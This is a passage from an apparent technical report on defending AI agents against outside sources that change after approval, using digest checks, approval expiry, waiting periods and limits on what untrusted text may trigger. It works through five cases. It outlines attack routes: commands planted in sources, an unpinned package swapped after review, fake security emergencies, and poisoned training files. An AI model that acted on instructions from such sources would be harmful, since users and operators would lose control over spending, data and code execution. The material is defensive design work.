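3. If the content doesn't match, the agent may go on using the old copy for information, as long as it gives the copy's date. It stops if the source gives instructions, or if the new version contains a new command, recipient, web address or permission. A reviewer sees the old and new lines together.
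4. Approval ends on a set date. It ends earlier if the source changes owner, somebody reports a security flaw in it, or its publisher withdraws it. The software must not renew the approval merely because the digest still matches.
5. No outside source may by itself cause the agent to spend money, delete data, run newly downloaded code, send private information to a new recipient, or change permissions. Nor may it change the list of approved sources. Each of these also needs authority from the user's own request or from rules that the operator wrote.

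Kolluri and colleagues have a useful way to reduce approvals. If an email contains ten to-do items, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. For a source that can change, the endorsement should apply to the stored text, because endorsing the address would also cover anything put there later.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. Comparing digests works whenever the software does it, and it protected teams during the attack on tj-actions. Researchers have tested limits on what untrusted text can trigger, but mainly on benchmarks. The support for waiting periods comes from reviews of past attacks, and Tanaka and colleagues leave the question of how well waiting works to future studies. The three grades, the expiry dates and the rules for mismatches are judgement calls, and nobody has tested the procedure as a whole.

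### Five cases

| Source | What the agent uses | Check before use | When approval ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited fact | Saved copy | Is the passage still on the live page, and has anyone retracted it? | After a correction or retraction, or on a set date |
| Price | Fresh value | Is the full total within the user's limit? | When the purchase is complete |
| Wiki page | A reviewed revision | Is the sentence still in the current version? | After a relevant edit, or on a set date |
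| Installation instructions | Approved command and pinned packages | Do the digests match, and are there new security notices? | After a security notice, or after a few months |
| Training dataset | Files that match the published digests | Does every file match before training starts? | Before each new training run |

A cited fact can still be correct when the source no longer matches the agent's saved copy. If a company has replaced its 2025 sales figure with the one for 2026, the agent can still cite the saved copy for 2025. If the company corrected the 2025 figure, the agent should use the correction and tell the user. Apart from retractions, most corrections require someone to read the new text.

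Before a purchase, the agent fetches the current price and, if the shop allows it, makes the order conditional on the price staying within the user's limit. This is one of the best-tested parts of the procedure, though Zheng and colleagues tested such conditions on a database, not in real shops.

How an agent should treat a wiki page depends on what it uses the page for. If the agent only wants a historical date, it can read a revision that has been public for at least a day and then check whether the sentence giving the date is still in the current version. If the page is a runbook like Srivastava's, the agent should follow only the approved snapshot. When somebody edits the runbook during an emergency, an engineer has to approve the new step, which takes time but is safer than letting every wiki editor control the servers.

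Installation instructions are the most dangerous of the five, because following them means running other people's code. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a January 2026 demonstration in which a harmless script named another package without pinning it to a specific version. An attacker could publish a harmful version after the review, and the script would fetch it on the next run. The operator therefore has to pin every package the command installs.

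An agent should wait three to seven days before installing a new package, but a security fix needs a prompt review. The reviewer should confirm the flaw through the package's security advisory or a second source, because an attacker may have invented the emergency. The agent should also check for known flaws before it installs anything. *YUL* (2026) points out that update services that scan a shared project detect an outdated package only after a developer has uploaded the change. By then, an agent may already have run the package on the developer's computer.

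Developers should fully check a training dataset before every run, because they can't simply remove a bad document from a finished model. For datasets made of links, they have to accept losing many images that changed harmlessly. For wiki text, they can apply the waiting period described earlier. They should also record the exact files used in each run, so that if a file is later found to be poisoned, they can tell which models were trained on it.
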